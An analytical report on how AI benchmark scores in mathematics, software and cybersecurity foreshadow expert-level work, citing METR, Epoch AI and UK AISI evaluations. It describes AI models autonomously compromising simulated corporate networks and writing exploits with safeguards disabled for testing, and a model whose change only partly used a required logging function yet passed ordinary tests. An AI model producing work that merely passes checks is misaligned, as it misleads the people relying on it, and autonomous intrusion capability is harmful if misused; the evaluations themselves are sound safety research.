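OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems and their solutions, which raises the question of contamination. The results don't support that suspicion, since GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of those 28 problems and 50% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld.

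GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the 2026 AIME, and *Beyond Benchmarks* concludes that such competitions no longer separate the leading models. On Tier 4, Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, both scored 87.8%.

Harder answer-only tests still rank models. *Beyond Benchmarks* gives seven models two scores: an average on final-answer competitions, including sets chosen because earlier models had failed on them, and a score on the proofs of the 2026 USAMO. The two scores correlate at about 0.84, but the rankings are far from identical. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.4 on answers (85.8% to 82.3%) but lower on proofs (74.4% to 95.2%). Seven models is a small sample, and *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that proof competitions this small can't reliably compare one model with another.

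### Open problems

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. More results followed over the summer, and in September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The problem is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The Tribune's *OpenAI claims solution to "Millennium Prize Math Problem" in just 88 hours* reports that as many as 10,000 agents worked on it.

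On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can concentrate. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, on how little room a needle needs to turn, and Stein's restriction conjecture. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката и* notes that mathematicians had proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and Kakeya in three in 2025.

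On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it within a day. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that superforecasters had put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year at 10%.

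A list of successes does not give a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not". To measure a success rate, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, chose 68 that were open in August 2026 and that he thought both hard and important. Each of five models had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, at a cost of over $220,000, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI's mass release of 6 October had a better yield on a less selective list, with 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems tried, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*.

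GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and 3% on Bloom's list, but this gap does not show that it falls short of an expert. Mathematicians had not solved any of the list's 68 problems, despite decades of attention to many of them, and few could expect to settle one in three days. Bloom's list is too hard to rank the other four models, which all scored zero, just as the AIME is too easy.

Outside benchmarks, Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

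### Why the forecast held

AI models' 2021 scores on school math problems turned out to be an early sign of research ability, which came sooner than almost anyone expected. The most likely reason is that computers can check mathematical answers with very little computation, which makes mathematics well suited to reinforcement learning.

In June 2025 Tao doubted that models could soon manage olympiad problems, because training on proofs seemed to require human graders: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." Two developments have since eased that constraint. First, models became competent graders. In 2025 Petrov and colleagues found that some models gave wrong proofs up to 22 times the points that human judges did, but on the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4's marks for three models came within one percentage point of the marks after human review. Second, Lean accepts or rejects proofs mechanically,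 and The Tribune describes OpenAI's systems as relying on reinforcement learning to produce Lean proofs.

The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. OpenAI has not published how it trained its olympiad model, and companies also put unusual effort into mathematics. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, expects the methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test" (quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). On either view, success in mathematics is weak evidence of how well models will do expert work that is hard to grade.

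Lean confirms that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to check that the statement is the right one and that the accompanying paper gives the same argument. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, describes a study led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

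### Choosing problems and explaining proofs

In all of these tests, people chose the questions. Erdős and Riemann posed theirs, Bloom picked his 68, and OpenAI supplied the list of 4,000. The choice matters because open problems vary enormously in value. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and could be solved with small changes to known techniques, though the unit distance conjecture was a famous exception. By Alpöge's own account of the Riemann proof, he chose the line of attack and Claude far outpaced him near the end. *Beyond Benchmarks* lists conjecturing and conveying ideas among the abilities that its tests leave out.

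Mathematicians complain most about how poorly AI-written proofs are explained. James Maynard, a Fields Medalist at Oxford, said it was "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper was "not written for humans" but could help the field after serious rewriting. Both spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Tao compared such proofs to machines that lift your weights for you at the gym, because much of the value of a hard problem lies in what people learn by struggling with it. If expert performance means meeting the standards experienced mathematicians set for their own work, the papers often fall short, although the proofs meet those standards.

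Some of this may be temporary. Mathematicians have had the Riemann proof for only two weeks, and Alpöge expects others to simplify it greatly. Exposition can also be graded. Human judges of the 2026 USAMO found GPT-5.4's proofs easier to follow than those of other models, though this earned it no extra points. In the second round of the First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, thirty expert referees assessed 39 AI submissions on ten research problems with no published solutions. They judged novelty, exposition and citations as well as correctness, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. But the organisers must find referees again for every new system, whereas Lean can check a new proof immediately. If quick automatic checking explains the rapid progress in proving theorems, models should learn to explain mathematics more slowly than they learned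 to prove it.

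## Software: from short exercises to code that maintainers accept

Researchers have tested AI models on software tasks at every level from learners' exercises to professional work, an unusually complete range. Beginners write short functions, junior developers fix reported bugs in other people's programs, and experienced developers write changes that a project's maintainers, the people responsible for its code, will accept. Because researchers can grade most answers by running the code, models should have improved quickly here for the same reason as in mathematics, and they have. But tests are a weaker check than Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step is right. A program can pass all its tests and still be wrong, or be too badly written for maintainers to accept.

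### Short functions and real bug reports

Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI published HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, in 2021. Each problem describes a function to write and has about eight tests on average. One problem is to decide whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Codex, OpenAI's programming model, solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt, and GPT-3, a general model, solved none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 92% in mid-2024, and HumanEval has since done little to distinguish the best models.

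SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a report and the code as it stood before a developer fixed the bug, and must write the fix. Two sets of hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 71% of HumanEval's short exercises that year but only about 2% of SWE-bench's problems. A high HumanEval score was therefore very weak evidence that a model could already do a junior developer's job.

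The HumanEval scores did much better as a forecast. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each SWE-bench problem, removed the unclear or unfair ones, and published the remaining 500 as SWE-bench Verified. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) reports that by December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 80.9% on it and GPT-5.2 80.0%.

Two months later OpenAI stopped reporting scores on its own benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3, one of the company's older models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details that the bug report never mentioned. One imported a function by a specific name, so correct fixes that used a different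 name failed. Others checked for features beyond those requested.

The audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 problems (16%) were faulty, compared with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, so the benchmark was already close to saturation at 80.9%.

Contamination, by contrast, raised scores. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's problems. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the report for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem given only its identification number. Since faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, nobody can work out the true score from a reported 80%.

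OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor in which it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on it in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### Changes that pass the tests and that maintainers would refuse

METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with human judgement. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per task, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent's code passed all the developers' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

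METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's changes and judged that none could be merged into the project's code without further work. Four had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one did not do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

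This was a small study of one model in a basic setup, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) addressed most of these weaknesses. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) METR had four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, review 296 changes that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

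The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

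The 68% acceptance rate means that maintainers rejected almost a third of the human changes their own projects had accepted, although they judged these changes to be about 90% of the way to acceptable on average. Expert acceptance is therefore a noisy standard, and no model should be expected to reach 100% on it.

The study also found that models with almost equal test results differed in code quality. GPT-5 had 61 changes that passed the tests, Claude Opus 4 had 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63, but the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the two Claude models.

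Whether test scores are rising faster than acceptance rates matters most for the forecast question. METR found that test scores rose faster by 9.6 points a year, but the evidence is weak. When METR kept only the models that were the best when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, making it indistinguishable from zero.

METR warned against reading the result as a limit on what models can do, because the models had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after a maintainer's comments. METR thought better instructions might remove many of the style faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025 and is now several generations old.

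### Wrong data that passes every test

Tests can also miss wrong results, which are more serious than poor style. Hua and colleagues audited 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a benchmark of commercially valuable software work, in which models must connect cloud and business services. In one task, the model must write a script that uploads a file of users, users.csv, to a dated folder in a simulated cloud store. Six tests check that the script runs and leaves a non-empty file in the right place and format.

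To see which errors these tests miss, Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts. The first uploads five invented users instead of the real ones, the second uploads only the first row of the file, and the third scrambles every email address. All three pass all six tests. Adding one check that compares the uploaded rows with the original file catches all three, and the correct solution still passes.

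In another task, the script is supposed to archive old tickets from a customer-support system. It passes all 14 tests even if it never contacts the system, uploads an empty table and reports that it archived no tickets.

The tests checked the data fully in 12 of the 25 tasks, partly in 10 and not at all in 3. Ten of the 12 fully checked tasks produce a single record or value, while 11 of the other 13 produce a collection of records, which is harder to check. Professional work more often produces collections than single values, so tests like these may well become less reliable as tasks become more realistic.

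The audit doesn't show how often models deliver wrong data. Hua and colleagues ran bad scripts on two of the tasks and judged the rest by reading the test code. A model's score on these tasks is an upper limit on how often it did the whole job correctly, but nobody knows how much lower the true rate is.

### FrontierCode

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, designed a benchmark around whether a maintainer would accept a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 of the projects' maintainers wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. Every task has a rubric, and some of its criteria are "blockers", which a change must meet for the maintainer to accept it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero; otherwise, it earns a weighted share of the points for the criteria it meets.

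Some of the grading methods address the failures described above. The benchmark requires the model's own tests to fail on the old, broken code, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the problem. Before a task is final, its author also acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a bad solution past the criteria.

In one task, the model must replace every warning message in a program with calls to a new function, LOG_WARNING. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of each long message and the old method for the remaining lines. The output is identical, so the code would pass an ordinary test. If someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each long message would be written to it. The maintainer counted this as a blocker.

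In June 2026 the same four models had scores on SWE-bench Pro and on FrontierCode's 50 hardest tasks.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | FrontierCode, 50 hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 4.7% |

The four models rank in the same order in both columns, and the correlation is about 0.97. A buyer who chose among them by SWE-bench Pro would also have chosen the best at FrontierCode, though four models is a small sample and the newest led both lists. The best model scores about one and a half times as high as the worst on SWE-bench Pro and about six times as high on FrontierCode, so the test-based benchmark ranks the models correctly but greatly understates the gaps between them.

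Scores have risen since. In Anthropic's own tests on FrontierCode 2.0, a later version, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026, against 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to The Geek's *Anthropic выпустила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2*. The rise from 29.3% does not measure progress, because the tasks and rules have changed between versions. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes, for example, that an intermediate version began to score runs as zero if they looked up solutions on the internet.

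The share of the model's changes that maintainers would merge could be higher or lower than its 49.1% score. Under the first version's scoring rule, the share of changes that clear every blocker is at least as high as the score, because an acceptable change can still lose points for style. But no maintainer reads the changes. Programs and a language model apply criteria that maintainers wrote in advance, and these may miss unforeseen faults. Human developers would probably also score well below 100%, given how many merged changes METR's maintainers refused.

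Other software tests from the same month only partly agree on how models rank. FrontierSWE v2 puts them in the same order as FrontierCode, with Fable 5.2 at 69.9%, GPT-6 Astra at 65.5% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 61.2%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The order of Anthropic's own models depends on the test. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* lists Fable 5.2 ahead of the cheaper Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (67.6% to 66.4%) but behind it on ProgramBench (85.6% to 91.2%). When models score this closely, their ranking on one software test is a weak guide to their ranking on another, and an even weaker guide to what maintainers would think of their code.

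### Time horizons

Fixed benchmarks saturate, and percentages on different benchmarks can't be compared. METR's time horizon avoids both problems by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete, defined as the time they take a skilled person.

METR pays people with relevant skills to do a set of tasks, most of them in software, and records how long they take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the method, explains that a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is two hours. METR then gives the same tasks to a model, with no time limit, and records which ones it completes.

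Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to this decline, with the probability of success p depending on the logarithm of the task's length t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b·(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

The number b sets how steeply success falls each time the length doubles. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The logarithm makes each doubling of length an equal step, from one-minute tasks to ten-hour tasks.

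In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. The two horizons are almost four doublings apart, which gives b ≈ 0.37. On this curve, the model would complete about 70% of tasks that take a person three hours. Horizons measure how long tasks take a person, so the model may finish a 14-hour task in much less time, but it fails about half of the tasks of that length.

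The horizon has grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, according to Understanding AI. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the original data showed a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or a little over threefold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates the recent rate on the updated task set at about tenfold a year, a doubling roughly every three and a half months. It also predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of the computing budget and can no longer grow faster than the rest.

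Critics have mostly attacked the measurement. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the estimates for the best models of 2025 depended heavily on 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. METR has since added longer tasks, but it timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more and estimated how long the others take. It calls its confidence intervals "very wide" and says the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

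*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* calls for tasks of 16 hours to five days and tests with the products that developers use, such as Claude Code, which may get better results from a model than METR's setup does. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) also says that much longer tasks are necessary.

The human times are also open to dispute. If METR's paid participants worked more slowly than professionals would on their own projects, the horizons are too long. Readers debated this objection on Transformer. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* suggests that the horizons may instead be too short, because people also fail more often at longer tasks. If a horizon compares a model with people instead of with a fixed 50% success rate, it can become absurdly long or infinite once the model's success rate falls no faster than theirs as tasks get longer.

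These objections concern the curve's accuracy, but its scope matters more for professional work. A trend in time horizons is evidence about longer tasks of the same kind with similar automatic grading, but only weak evidence about different kinds of tasks or stricter standards, even for tasks of the same length.

In a 2025 METR study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted software tasks averaging 1.3 hours. Its time horizon was about an hour, so it should have succeeded at slightly under half of them. It passed the tests on 38%, roughly as expected, but METR reviewed its work on 15 of the tasks and found none that a maintainer could merge.

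One participant in the Transformer debate replied that METR had found similar growth outside software. That is a good reason to expect horizons to lengthen in many fields, but each field needs its own measurement, because horizons in two fields can grow at the same rate while one remains much shorter than the other. Forecasters who use the "benchmarks and gaps" method accept this and add time for the abilities that benchmarks leave out.

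### Whole projects

In 2026 developers began giving models projects much longer than any task in METR's set. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, described the largest case in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026). Claude translated Bun's roughly 535,000 lines from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. That is almost 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person could read closely.

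Anthropic reports similar results. According to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the payments company Stripe said that Fable 5 took one day to make a change throughout a codebase of 50 million lines, which would have taken a whole team over two months. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the newer model helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes a service that starts about 26 times faster after the model helped rewrite it from Python into Rust. The same model coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to write a prototype operating system from scratch that starts up on a laptop.

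These are professional achievements, and nobody in 2021 could have predicted them from a score of 28.8% on HumanEval. But they are selected examples, and Tao's complaint that companies announce their successes in mathematics and not their failures applies here too. Anthropic sells the model used in all of them and has owned Bun since December 2025. Most of the examples are translations or migrations, in which the old program defines what the new one must do. Engineers can run both and compare the results, so this work is easier to check than most software of its size. The operating system is the exception, but it is a prototype.

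OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed, without help, the research tasks that staff gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate was 46% in October, up from 23% in March. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, gives about 70% for tasks of that length. The comparison is rough because the agents and tasks differ, but the newer agents succeeded less often on OpenAI's own work than would be expected from the older model's curve.

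OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users, even though HumanEval, SWE-bench and most of METR's tasks test code writing. Code that serves models has to run quickly and reliably on a company's own machines under heavy use, and fit into a large system that outsiders have never seen. The 25% may overstate the agents' ability, since staff presumably give them tasks they think an agent can manage.

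## Cybersecurity: from apprentice tasks to expert tasks

Most cybersecurity tests for AI models use a format called capture the flag. The designer hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a protected system, and the model passes if it retrieves the flag. A program can check the answer instantly, as in mathematics and software. Some testers also rate each task by the experience a person would need to complete it, so the tests range from beginner to expert level.

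The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested models in this way since 2023. It has 96 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and web security, and uses 70 of them to compare models over time. A footnote to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the number of tasks at each level.

| Level | Experience a person would need | Tasks |
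|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little knowledge of security | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The boundaries between levels are approximate. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published earlier, put apprentice tasks at less than a year of experience. The expert level also has so few tasks that each one is worth 12.5 percentage points.

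### Success rates by level

In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks. By 2025 they completed about 50%, and that year AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one expert task. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

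The 50% and the 73% are not directly comparable because AISI gave models up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments they read and write) for each apprentice task but up to 50 million for each expert task. Higher token limits raise success rates, so part of the rapid progress on expert tasks comes from longer attempts.

Even so, models improved in the order of the levels. They became competent at apprentice tasks before they could do more than a few expert ones, and the apprentice scores of 2024 were a sign of expert scores to come. The levels are a weaker guide to what a model can do at a given moment. In 2025 the best models still failed half the apprentice tasks, yet one of them completed work meant for people with ten years' experience, a combination that would be very rare in a person.

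The pace was harder to predict than the order. The suite went from nearly impossible for models to nearly saturated in about two and a half years. AISI also calculates time horizons from these tasks, at 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, as AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Even with the smaller budget, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the suite's six longest tasks, which take an expert eight hours or more. Without that cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

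### From single tasks to whole networks

Real attacks take many steps across many machines, and at first AI models' success on short tasks did not carry over to them. In April 2025 the training company Hack The Box ran a contest between AI and human teams. The AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy tasks, about as well as the 403 human teams, but the humans did far better on the multi-step final tasks, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025).

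Much of this gap arises because the chance of failure compounds over many steps. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model that fails one step can't recover. With a 90% chance of success at each step, it finishes the attack 3% of the time. At 95% it finishes 19% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 72% of the time. Models can retry, so the real numbers differ, but a gain on short tasks that is too small to notice on a nearly saturated test can still produce a very large gain on a long task.

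AISI built simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges, to test models on long attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on another network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, not the industrial ones. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

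Neither network had defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access.

The ranges also show how well short tasks rank models. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks at all four levels, but on The Last Ones it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell behind Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model, on The Last Ones. So apprentice-level scores predicted expert-level scores well, but both were less reliable predictors of performance on a whole attack. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few networks and cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks security skill or the ability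 to keep a long plan going.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route that its designers planted for the attacker to find.

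On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models had taken control of the target systems in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one more, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

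Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off. The network ran automatic protection software, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the intrusion. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons, and that the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, although they had no login credentials. The error was in the network, so it probably gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same advantage. If so, it makes the newer models' success less impressive but does not explain why the older one failed.

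Other test conditions may make the results understate the models' abilities. AISI thinks better software around the models, larger budgets or a person steering them could all improve the results, according to Help Net Security. Peter Haigh, a senior official at the NCSC, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. But he cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

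Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about the model's success rate on this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have only a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve. The results are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all 23 successful runs attacked the same one, so what Kane calls the generalization step rests on a sample of one network.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%. A buyer or regulator who saw only those two scores would have thought the models nearly equal, but one solved Zero Energy every time and the other never did.

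The models also scored almost the same on evasion, 52% for GPT-6 Astra and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Evasion would matter most against a live security team, which Zero Energy did not have. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but OpenAI reported that expert testers had used it to break into hardened browsers. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning across these tests, so a result on one hardened target is weak evidence about another.

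### ExploitBench and ExploitGym

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, and an exploit uses that flaw to make the program do something it should not. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two benchmarks from May 2026, test whether models can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit, which is expert work. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym.

ExploitBench consists of 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Its designers chose vulnerabilities known, or strongly suspected, to let an attacker run any code. Models get partial credit for each capability they gain on the way to that goal. In *ExploitBench* (2026), Mythos Preview reached it on 18 of the 41.

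*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) contains 898 vulnerabilities from a much wider range of software: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from the V8 JavaScript engine and 193 from the Linux kernel. It gives no partial credit, and a model succeeds only if it retrieves a hidden flag and a second model, after reading the record of its work, judges that it used the intended flaw. With two hours for each task, Mythos Preview solved 157 (17%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%). GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%, but OpenAI tested it without a time limit, so the increase since May is not an exact measure of progress.

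Much of the gap between 100% and 42.4% comes from how the designers chose the tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the ExploitGym team's estimate that only 60% to 70% of its vulnerabilities can be exploited in this way, even with the usual protections switched off. If OpenAI tested under the same conditions, GPT-6 Astra solved 61% to 71% of the solvable tasks. The rest of the gap could reflect the lack of partial credit or the wider range of software.

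All three models still rank in the same order on both benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench and 30.3% on ExploitGym, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 70% and 22.0%. But a perfect score on one expert test did not mean that a model had mastered the skill, even as measured by a similar test.

Contamination is another possible reason for the perfect score, since details of old vulnerabilities are often public. OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%, or 11.5% in a run that hit fewer limits on its length. The drop from 100% is not a measure of contamination alone, because the new test counts only full success and some of its vulnerabilities may not allow it. But the new results do show that the older test compressed the difference between the models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than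 three quarters as high as GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, and less than a third as high on the new vulnerabilities.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many benchmarks. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about the two skills.

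The jump in performance on exploits was real. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Nearly saturated benchmarks had partly misled the sceptics, as had scores from an early version of Mythos Preview that performed close to the level of GPT-5.5.

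Epoch AI could not find a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities that could still measure progress, so it looked at real results. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models to search for flaws, and older models with the same budget might have found many of them. There is some evidence for this from curl, a very widely used and heavily checked program whose maintainers had already run several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools.

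Epoch AI thinks the practical gain is mostly that people spend less time checking a model's reports. A model that can build an exploit can confirm that a flaw is real before reporting it, which reduces false alarms. Mythos Preview was also better at judging which flaws were serious. None of the benchmarks in the index directly measured the time saved.

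## Medicine: from licensing exams to patient care

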